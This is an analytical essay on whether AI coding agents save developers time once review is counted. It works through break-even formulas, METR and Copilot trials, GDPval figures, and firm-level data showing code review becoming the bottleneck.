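An agent saves time on a task only if instructing it, checking its work and dealing with its failures take less time than doing the task by hand. On plausible assumptions, the limit on review time is about two and a half hours for a four-hour task. For a 20-minute task it is nine minutes, which is less than it takes to read a typical AI-generated change. These limits ignore faults that the reviewer misses. When those are included, the right amount of review also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how much damage they do.

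### The break-even rule

Let h be the time a person needs to do the task unaided, a the time spent instructing the agent and waiting for it, r the review time, and p the chance that the result is usable. If it is unusable, the person does the task by hand after all, which takes h. The expected time with the agent is therefore

a + r + (1 − p) × h

Delegation saves time if this total is less than h, which means that

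r < p × h − a

The right-hand side is the break-even review time. It equals the hours of work the agent is expected to save the person, minus the time it took to get the agent's result.

| | Four-hour task | 20-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Time unaided (h) | 240 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Chance of a usable result (p) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Instructing and waiting (a) | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Expected work spared (p × h) | 168 minutes | 14 minutes |
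| Break-even review time | 153 minutes (2.55 hours) | 9 minutes |

A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour needs nine minutes for a 30-line change and 153 minutes for a 510-line one. The median AI-generated change, at 89 lines, takes about 27 minutes at that rate and 11 minutes at 500 lines an hour. Delegating a 20-minute task therefore saves time only if the change is shorter than the median or the reviewer skims it.

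Waiting counts towards *a* only if the person can't use the time. If three of the five minutes in the short task are spent waiting and the person uses them for something else, the limit rises from 9 to 12 minutes, minus the time it takes to refocus on the task.

The 0.7 for p is an assumption, but it is close to merge rates in public projects. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that projects had merged 65.0% of 8,106 agent PRs that fixed problems, or 71% excluding PRs still open. The rate ranged from 42.9% for Devin to 81.6% for OpenAI's Codex. For the 20-minute task, the limit would be under 4 minutes at Devin's rate and about 11 minutes at Codex's.

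A merge is only a rough sign that the result was usable. Of the PRs closed without merging, 22.1% were closed because another PR had resolved the issue, so some of those fixes may have been usable. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged agent changes meant to speed up programs, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. People may also have repaired a change before merging it, as the .NET team often did. Test results are a worse guide to p, because METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that pass.

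### Why experts lose first

Suppose an expert who knows the code can do a task in 20 minutes and a newcomer needs an hour. If both spend five minutes instructing the same agent, it saves the expert time only if review takes less than 9 minutes. For the newcomer, the limit is 37 minutes.

The expert probably reviews faster too, but that may not be enough. Dividing the rule by h gives the largest share of the unaided time that review can take:

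r ÷ h < p − a ÷ h

The expert can spend up to 45% of the unaided time on review, and the newcomer 62%. The expert's share is lower because five minutes of instruction takes up a quarter of the expert's 20 minutes but only a twelfth of the newcomer's hour. If the task takes less than a ÷ p unaided, here about seven minutes, delegation loses time even if nobody checks the result. Productivity trials can test whether experts lose time, but only if they count the time spent checking.

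Longer tasks leave more time for review, but they also tend to need more of it. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) divides human effort into specifying the work, verifying it, correcting it and splitting it into pieces an agent can handle. If each of these grows in proportion to the task, a better agent reduces the human share of the work, but doubling the task still doubles the human effort. Liang acknowledges that this result mostly follows from the assumptions, and that automated tests could stop verification time from growing with the size of the task.

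Agents may also fail more often on long tasks. If p falls to 0.3 on the four-hour task, the break-even review time drops from 153 minutes to 57.

### Repairing a failure or trying again

People often fix an agent's change instead of starting again. If a repair takes g on average, the rule becomes

r < h − a − (1 − p) × g

When g equals h, this is the original rule. If a repair takes a third as long as the whole task, the limit rises from 153 to 201 minutes for the four-hour task and from 9 to 13 minutes for the 20-minute one.

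METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined 15 changes that an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made to two large public projects. None was ready to merge. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix one, or 26 minutes for the four that passed the project's tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original maintainers had taken, on average, to do such tasks themselves.

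By those averages, an agent can save time even if its work always needs repair. Doing the task by hand takes 78 minutes and repairing the agent's attempt takes 42, which leaves 36 minutes for instruction and review. METR describes the repair times as very rough, and the people who made the estimates were not the projects' maintainers. The agent is also old by now, so the example is better evidence of the value of repair than of how current agents perform.

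Repair can also take longer than a fresh start, especially when the agent has misunderstood the task. A person who recognises this immediately loses no more than under the original rule, but one who gives up after an hour of repair loses that hour on top of the time it takes to do the task by hand.

The person can also send the agent back until it succeeds. If every attempt takes a + r and has the same chance of success, p, the average number of attempts is 1 ÷ p, so the expected time is (a + r) ÷ p. This is less than h exactly when r is less than p × h − a, the same condition as before. Retrying therefore increases the time saved when delegation is worthwhile and the time lost when it isn't. In practice, feedback from the first review may raise the chance of success on the next attempt and make the next review quicker.

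### The same calculation in GDPval

OpenAI used the same reasoning in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to estimate how much time its models could save professionals. The tasks came from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, property managers and software developers, so the results describe office work in general, and coding is a small part of it.

For 220 of these tasks, experts reported spending an average of 404 minutes on the work. Other experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a result for the first time. The researchers set *a* to the model's running time and *p* to its win rate, which is how often graders preferred its work to a human expert's. They assumed the expert would redo everything else from scratch. The break-even times below follow from their figures.

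| Model | Win rate | Break-even review time | Speed-up with one attempt | Speed-up with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 49 minutes | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 115 minutes | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 140 minutes | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 153 minutes | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

With GPT-4o, the 109 minutes of review is more than twice the break-even time, so the expert would work faster alone, and retrying loses even more time. With GPT-5, one attempt saves 44 minutes per task. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported OpenAI's figure that models complete these tasks about a hundred times faster than experts, but noted that the figure counts only the model's running time.

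The estimate for GPT-5 is probably too low in one respect, because a result can be usable without being better than an expert's. When other experts re-examined the results that had lost to an expert's, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If people accepted all the rest, p would be about 0.82 and the speed-up about 2.2 times. Newer models also do better. An update to *GDPval* reports that the top model matched or beat experts in roughly 74% of comparisons.

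In another respect the estimate is too high, because it leaves out the time spent writing instructions. The tasks came with full context, which someone would normally have to put together. If that took the expert more than 44 minutes, GPT-5's saving from a single attempt would disappear.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates that GPT-5 would make experts 3.56 times as fast if fixing a bad result took no time. Even a perfect model that answered instantly would make them at most 3.7 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result. Any further gain would have to come from faster or less frequent review.

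### How long to review when faults can escape

A longer review catches more faults, and the reviewer has to decide when to stop. So far, we have assumed that review takes a fixed amount of time and always reveals whether a result is usable.

Suppose that a change contains a hidden fault with probability b, and that the fault will cost L hours if it escapes. The chance of finding it within a review of length r is

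d(r) = 1 − exp(−r ÷ τ)

where exp is the exponential function and τ (tau) is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. If τ is half an hour, a 30-minute review catches 63% of faults, an hour catches 86% and 90 minutes catches 95%. Each extra minute catches fewer than the last. The total expected cost is the review time plus the loss from faults that escape:

r + b × L × exp(−r ÷ τ)

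The reviewer should stop when one more minute of reading prevents less than one minute of expected loss. That happens at

best r = τ × ln(b × L ÷ τ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If b × L is less than τ, the best review time is zero. The table uses L = 40 hours and τ = 0.5 hours.

| Chance of a fault (b) | Best review time | Faults caught | Expected loss per change after review |
|---|---|---|---|
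| 20% | 1.39 hours | 94% | 0.5 hours |
| 10% | 1.04 hours | 88% | 0.5 hours |
| 5% | 0.69 hours | 75% | 0.5 hours |
| 2% | 0.24 hours | 38% | 0.5 hours |
| 1% | None | 0% | 0.4 hours |

As the agent improves from a 20% fault rate to 2%, the best review time falls from 83 minutes to 14, but the expected loss stays at τ. A fault escapes in 1.25% of changes either way, because the reviewer spends less time checking the better agent's work. Lijo derives a similar result from the theory of searching for hidden objects, and concludes that a better model speeds up checked work but doesn't reduce the faults left in it. Fewer faults remain only when the fault rate is so low that checking is no longer worth the time, or when faults become easier to find.

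The break-even rule should also include the expected loss from faults that review misses. For the four-hour task with a 20% fault rate, the best review takes 1.39 hours and leaves an expected loss of 0.5 hours. The total of 1.89 hours is below the limit of 2.55, so delegation still saves about 40 minutes. For the 20-minute task, review and expected loss total 44 minutes even at a 2% fault rate, against a limit of nine minutes. Code that people write has faults too, so a fair comparison subtracts the loss those faults would have caused. If that loss were half an hour per task, delegating the short task would still lose time.

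A team that doesn't know L can work out how much time a defect would have to take up to cancel the saving. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects in every hundred tasks. The tool saves time overall only if each defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

### Misjudging the risk

The best review time depends on the reviewer's estimate of the fault rate, and trusting an agent too much is worse than trusting it too little. Suppose the rate is 20% but the reviewer believes it is 2%. The review takes 14 minutes instead of 83, which saves 69 minutes, but 12.5% of changes now carry a defect that the review missed, and the expected loss rises from half an hour to five hours. The net loss is about 3.3 hours per change. A reviewer who believes the rate is 20% when it is 2% wastes about 42 minutes.

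Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked figures in short business briefs against company filings. Wrong figures appeared in 30% of the drafts. When the prompt stated this rate, no finished brief contained a wrong figure. When the prompt stated a rate of 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The formula predicts that review time should change gradually with the fault rate, but in a related test the reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing. People may behave differently.

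A reviewer who judges the risk correctly can still check too little if someone else will bear most of the loss. A reviewer who counts only the four hours they will bear themselves, a tenth of the loss, will again stop after 14 minutes, and the organisation's expected loss will again be five hours. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict between workers and their employers in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. They find that small differences in how well workers detect errors can switch them abruptly between doing a task by hand, delegating it and checking the result, and delegating it without checking. Access to AI can then make some workers less valuable to their employers, even though each worker is acting sensibly in their own interest.

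*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a similar pressure across the economy. As automation gets cheaper and the experts who can check it remain scarce, firms have a growing incentive to use unchecked work and let hidden risks build up.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a reviewer who keeps reading will eventually find any fault. But some faults appear only when the code runs on real data, or depend on a requirement that nobody wrote down. If reading can't reveal a quarter of the faults, then at a 20% fault rate those faults alone add an average of two hours per change, however long the review lasts. Reviewers' attention also fades. Smart Bear advised them to stop after 60 to 90 minutes, and the best review time of 83 minutes is near the end of that range.

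The formula also treats each change as containing at most one fault, unconnected to faults in other changes. An agent that misunderstands a project's rules may repeat the same mistake in dozens of changes. Finding one instance can expose the rest, but missing the pattern can do far more damage than missing one isolated fault. The formula also leaves out repair time, which Lijo's version includes.

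A team can't look up the fault rate, b, either. By Lijo's method, a team would need about 240 changes in a row that careful checks found to be clean to show with 95% confidence that b is below 1.25%, the point at which review is no longer worthwhile in the example. A new model or a different kind of task would require a new count.

Rare, very large losses cause the most serious trouble, because a team's records may contain none. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 faults each cause a loss of 40 hours, but one exposes customers' data and causes a loss of 100,000 hours. The average loss is then about 140 hours, and the best review time at a 2% fault rate is 52 minutes instead of 14. Without review, such a disaster would occur about once in 50,000 changes. A team that merges 60 changes a week would wait 16 years on average to see one, and until then it would calculate from its records that 14 minutes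 was the best review time.

Patwardhan and colleagues point out that GDPval's time savings leave out such losses. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic if used, which is at most 1.8% of all its results. If reviewers missed one in ten of those, and each miss lost people about 400 hours on average, the losses would cancel the 44 minutes saved per task.

Averages are also the wrong guide when a single loss could close the company, since time saved on other changes can't make up for it. The team could instead set a maximum acceptable chance of disaster and review long enough to meet it. With τ at half an hour, each tenfold reduction in that chance takes another 69 minutes of reading. The team could spend that long on a few critical changes, but a fault missed after several hours of reading may be one that reading can't reveal. Releasing the change to a small group of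 users first would limit the damage from such a fault.

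## Are developers faster with agents once checking is counted?

Developers probably do finish their own tasks faster with today's agents, even counting the time they spend checking. The size of the gain is uncertain because the clearest trial used early-2025 tools and many developers now refuse to do half their work without AI, which distorts newer trials. None of the main studies counts the time of the colleagues who review the finished change.

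### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. All were regular contributors to public projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and they had worked on those projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, developers using AI would not look more productive just because they wrote longer code or split their work into more PRs.

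The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. On 136 of them, they could use any AI tool they liked or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The difference was 34% before the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. By the developers' own estimates, the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

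These figures include developers' own checking. Developers reported the active time they spent before opening a PR, including any time spent instructing the AI and correcting its work, and the time they spent on changes after a colleague's review. They left out the days spent waiting for that review, and nobody recorded how long the colleague spent reviewing. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when they could use AI and 9 minutes when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance.

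### How much of the slowdown checking explains

The developers also recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled the developers' activities in 84 hours of usable video. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, they also spent less time testing. Prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output took more time than the developers had saved. The developers were also idle slightly more often.

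Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of developers' time on AI tasks, and waiting took about 4%. The table applies those shares to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Task without AI | 100 |
| Same task with AI | 119 |
| Reviewing and cleaning up AI output (9% of 119) | 11 |
| Waiting for the AI (4% of 119) | 5 |
| Task with AI if reviewing and cleaning up took no time | 108 |
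| Task with AI if waiting took no time either | 104 |

The time spent reviewing and cleaning up therefore equals a little over half of the 19 extra minutes. Without that time, the average task would still have taken about 8% longer with AI.

The full verification tax was probably higher than 9%, because the researchers labelled time spent writing a new prompt after rejecting the AI's code as prompting. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and doing it by hand. All said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Rush told Fortune that most participants spent a lot of time making even useful output fit the project. If rework outside the 9% took another eight minutes per task, the verification tax would account for the whole slowdown. That is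 plausible, but the main activity labels don't separate first prompts from corrections.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence that five contributed:

- Developers expected too much from AI and may have used it when it slowed them down.
- They already knew the code very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

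The slowdown was larger on tasks developers knew well, which fits the break-even rule's prediction that experts gain least. On tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, they were no slower with it. They seem to have known which tasks were better suited to AI, even though they overestimated how much it would help. The researchers warn that these comparisons involve too few tasks to be conclusive.

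Developers in the study who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the slowdown. Weak models probably don't explain it either, since most developers used what were then leading models. However, the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor was faster with AI, so long practice may help.

### Felt speed and measured speed

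Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

Developers may make this mistake partly because working with AI can feel easier. Some participants said it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. A developer who values the easier work may be right to keep the tool, but can't use the feeling of ease to judge how much time it saves.

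People sometimes underestimate how much AI tools speed up their work. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a trial of GitHub Copilot with 95 developers, those with the tool were 55.8% faster, but participants guessed 35% on average. That average includes guesses from a control group that had only watched a video about Copilot.

More recent self-reports are much higher than any gain measured in these trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI for quick extras they would not otherwise have built, such as a data dashboard. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. The survey relied on volunteers,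 and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

Engineers can feel more productive with AI while other parts of their work get worse. Engineering Enablement's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* describes a study in which Vella and Blincoe surveyed 95 engineers twice, six months apart. Both times, 84% said AI had made them more productive, but the share who said some aspect of their working experience had got worse rose from 14% to 27%.

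### METR's second trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. METR again randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
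|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the estimates probably understate the speed-up, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

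More developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Some developers also didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

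Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and struggled to say how long each task had taken. A trial that times one task at a time can also miss the benefit of running several agents at once.

METR (2026) estimated the time saved in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR divided that by the time each person had spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13, and the person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average. METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people choose tasks that suit AI and some of the work would not otherwise have been worth doing. The method can also miss checking time. It counts a ten-minute period only if the person typed a message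 during it, so half an hour spent reading a diff without typing a message would not count.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), used METR's published data to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. AI reduced time by about 6% across all the developers in the second trial, and by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains would have been near the top of the observed range, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large gain, and no analysis of the submitted tasks can show what happened on the missing ones.

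### Studies that found larger gains

The 2023 Copilot trial gave every participant the same short exercise, writing a simple web server in JavaScript. The estimated gain was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Participants could see the tests their program had to pass, so they had little to check, and no colleague had to review or maintain the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain.

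A randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found an average gain of 26%. Its main measure was the number of pull requests, so the gain does not account for the time colleagues spent reviewing them. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. That fits the results of METR's first trial.

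*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) studied 16,223 engineers at Microsoft over 43 weeks in 2025. It compared each engineer's output in weeks of heavy Copilot use with their output in weeks without it, so lasting differences in skill or role could not explain the result. It also adjusted for time spent in code editors and web browsers, since people may both use Copilot more and finish more work in busy weeks.

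| Copilot interactions in a week | Change in completed PRs, compared with no use |
|---|---|
| 1 to 41 | +21.0% |
| 42 to 164 | +39.4% |
| 165 or more | +40.5% |

If effort per PR fell in proportion, completing 40.5% more PRs in the same time would mean spending about 29% less time on each. This estimate is rough because output at Microsoft did not rise in proportion to coding time.

The researchers tested several other explanations. The increase was largest for PRs that changed seven or more files, so engineers were not simply splitting their work into smaller PRs. Using Copilot in programs such as Word and Excel was almost unrelated to the number of PRs, which suggests that general enthusiasm for AI did not cause the increase.

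The engineers may still have used Copilot more in weeks when their tasks were easier or suited it better. The study did not assign Copilot use at random, and developers in METR's first trial could tell which tasks suited AI. In the researchers' model, heavy Copilot use had the same effect on PRs as about 16 extra hours of coding a week, which is so large that it is harder to rule out differences in the tasks. Like Toub's account of the .NET project, this is also a company's study of its own product.

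This measure of the author's gain also leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing. Engineers reviewed more PRs in the weeks when they used Copilot heavily, so their extra output did not come from doing fewer reviews. Their teammates also completed 1% to 2% more PRs in those weeks, so any extra reviewing did not visibly reduce the team's output. But the reviews may have been done a week later or by another team, and the number of reviews doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code.

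### Evidence from late 2026

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two AI models, so no one had to work without AI. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them to speed up a program that trains AI models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match what the others achieved in eight hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

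The result suggests that trials from 2025 understate what current models can do. But it comes from one task, where progress is unusually easy to check because a computer can time the program. It also doesn't show how long people would have needed without AI.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a larger trial, which gave 400 social scientists who use code in their work access to Claude Code and compared them with a control group. After six months, those with access had started 14% more data-based projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months may be too short for extra projects to become papers, and the trial measured output rather than hours. Still, it shows that measuring only the early stages of work can reveal a gain that hasn't yet reached the finished product.

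Some of the best evidence on current agents is not public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information about how much AI was speeding up its own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### The best current answer

The main studies differ in what they measure, but all of them leave out reviewers' time.

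| Study | What it measured | Result with AI | Author's checking counted? | Reviewers' time counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Copilot trial | Time on one set exercise | 55.8% faster | Yes, but little needed | No reviewers |
| Three-company trial | Output, mainly PRs | 26% more | Indirectly | No |
| Becker and colleagues | Author's time on tasks fixed in advance | 19% more time | Yes | No |
| METR's second trial | Author's time on tasks fixed in advance | 18% less for returning developers, 4% less for new ones | Yes | No |
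| Heilman and colleagues | PRs for the same coding and browser time | 40.5% more in heavy-use weeks | Indirectly | No |

The slowdown in early 2025 was probably real for experienced developers working on code they knew well, though its size is uncertain. By late 2025, these developers were probably saving time. Both of METR's new estimates point to a saving, and the developers and tasks missing from its trial would probably have shown larger gains. The estimates for 2025 from METR, TFD and the Microsoft study range from about 4% to 29% of the author's time saved per task. Current agents probably save more, at least on tasks where the result is easy to check.

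A team's time savings are much less certain once reviewers' time is included. Suppose a task takes its author two hours without AI and produces a 33-line change. A colleague who reads 200 lines an hour reviews it in ten minutes. Saving 18% of the author's time saves about 22 minutes, and saving 4% saves about five.

In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task, though this difference could be due to chance. If the change is 47% longer, the colleague needs about five more minutes to read it, so the larger saving falls to 17 minutes and the smaller one disappears. If the change is 2.7 times as long, like the median AI-generated change in the data from Tran and colleagues, the colleague needs 17 extra minutes, so the larger saving falls to about five minutes and the smaller one becomes a loss of 12. Some of that extra length may come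 from people using AI for bigger tasks, so 17 minutes may be too high for a task of fixed size.

Reviewers appear to face extra work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found, using data from 718 firms, that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more changes needed revision.

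## Who does the checking when a whole organisation uses agents?

A developer who hands a task to an agent saves time, but a colleague usually has to review the result. At one company where the number of pull requests tripled, reviewers could not keep up, and almost a third of changes got no human review. At several hundred other firms, where the increase was smaller, people kept reviewing but spent more of their working time on it, and changes waited longer for approval.

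### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity, measured by merged PRs per engineer, within twelve months. The company did not limit engineers' use of AI coding tools. The study, by He, Agarwal and colleagues, covers 196,212 PRs by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used Cursor or Claude Code and how much.

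The company reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output hardly changed when the email went out. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more.

The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. They then compared that change with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months, to cancel out company-wide effects such as a busy season. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The true effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Stricter methods put the average increase as low as 14%, but they tend to understate a gain that grows over time.

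The median PR grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, so developers did not reach the goal by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Output rose by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Managers' output rose the most, by about 86%, probably because AI let people who had written little code write more of it, and other people then had to review those changes.

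### Who reviewed the extra changes

The company also had more active developers by April 2026, so its total number of PRs grew 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, which left each reviewer with about twice as many to review.

The share of PRs that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these shares to a company that starts with 100 PRs and ends with 310.

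| | Of the first 100 PRs | Of the later 310 PRs | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Automated review, with or without a human one | 19 | 260 | 14 times |

Reviewers commented on more PRs in total than before, but the number of PRs grew much faster. The median reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

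Reviewers can't have read everything closely. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. At 200 lines an hour, a colleague would have needed 26 hours a month to read the earlier amount and 63 hours to read the later one. In comparison, 84% of research software engineers reported spending at most five hours a week on review, or about 22 hours a month. Reading every line thoroughly was therefore barely possible even before output doubled. The time needed is somewhat lower than these estimates, because the totals include deleted lines and automatically generated files, which take little reading.

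### Costs that the target left out

After the company announced its goal, PRs it had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than other PRs to go from first human review to being merged or closed. The researchers compared PRs by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. The AI-written PRs drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of review, so repeated rework probably doesn't explain the delay. The 20% measures elapsed time, not effort, and the AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

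Overall delays rose, then fell because the company let more changes bypass human review, including through a system in which AI reviewed and approved some of them automatically. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of merged PRs took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this threshold had dropped by early 2026. People did not review faster, and among PRs with a substantive review, the same threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before AI use took off.

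The company's target measured the authors' extra output but not these effects on reviewers or the cost of the tools. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per PR rose more than tenfold.

Reverts stayed at about the same share of PRs even though review was thinner. In the week after an AI-written PR merged, authors opened more bug fixes, but they also opened more PRs for new features, by almost the same margin, so they seem to have been busier overall. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they don't rule out undiscovered faults, outages, or code that will be hard to maintain.

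### Longer reviews at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton studied a much wider range of companies, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams. They measured how firms changed after adopting AI tools and compared them with firms that adopted later or not at all. Companies often need months to get security and legal approval for a new tool. Chen and Stratton argue that how long this takes has little to do with how fast a firm is growing, so differences in when firms adopted AI can help reveal its effect.

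The paper's estimates have changed as its data have grown. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March 2026, and the November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026. The November figures here and below come from Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Change after adopting coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
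| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| PRs | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change, and no more than 12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

An issue counts as resolved once engineers have put the finished work into use, so a resolved issue is closer than a PR to something a customer would notice. The newer estimates may be higher because agents improved between March and August 2026, though the set of firms also changed. Jellyfish reported that an early version, with data from 500 companies, found no significant increase in features shipped. The increase in finished work is therefore much less certain than the increase in code.

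In every version, finished work grew more slowly than code. Economists call the share of a gain that carries over from one stage of production to the next its pass-through. In the November figures, pass-through from PRs to resolved issues is 13.7 ÷ 35.7, or 38%. Older figures from Faros AI, cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), suggest a lower rate of about 21%, since teams with high AI use merged 98% more PRs but completed only 21% more tasks. The Faros figures compare different teams, which may have differed in more than their use of AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that gains in writing code shrank before release, which they attributed to human bottlenecks.

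Chen and Stratton identify code review as the bottleneck for agents. In the November figures, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, reviews took 58.5% longer once begun, and comments per change rose by 38.6%.

Woodruff argues that the gap between PRs and resolved issues shows that reviewers are doing their job by catching poor changes and sending them back. The rise in revisions reported in the August version is consistent with this, but doesn't show that poor changes account for the whole gap. Engineers may also have used agents for small improvements that nobody had filed as an issue. Chen and Stratton tested one other explanation, that issues had become larger, by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each one. They found no change in the average predicted time.

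### How the hours moved from coding to review

Woodruff also reports Chen and Stratton's estimates that time spent on coding fell by 22.7% and time spent on review rose by 43.4%. Whether someone saves time overall depends on how they divided their time between coding and review before. The table applies both percentages to two imaginary engineers who each spend 25 hours a week on coding and review.

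| | Engineer who mostly codes | Engineer who mostly reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Coding before agents | 22 hours | 10 hours |
| Reviewing before agents | 3 hours | 15 hours |
| Coding time saved | 5.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Extra reviewing time | 1.3 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Overall change | 3.7 hours saved | 4.2 hours added |

The engineer who mostly codes would probably report, correctly, that agents save them time, but the two engineers together need about half an hour more each week than before. The percentages are averages, so real engineers may differ from both examples. An organisation saves time overall only if its review time used to be less than about half its coding time.

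The estimates also suggest that most of the added review work came from the larger number of PRs, and that each one took only slightly more effort. If total review time rose by 43.4% and the number of PRs by 35.7%, people spent about 6% more time on each PR. Most of the 58.5% increase in the length of a review would then be time when reviewers weren't working on it, perhaps because they were dividing their attention among more changes or waiting for authors to reply.

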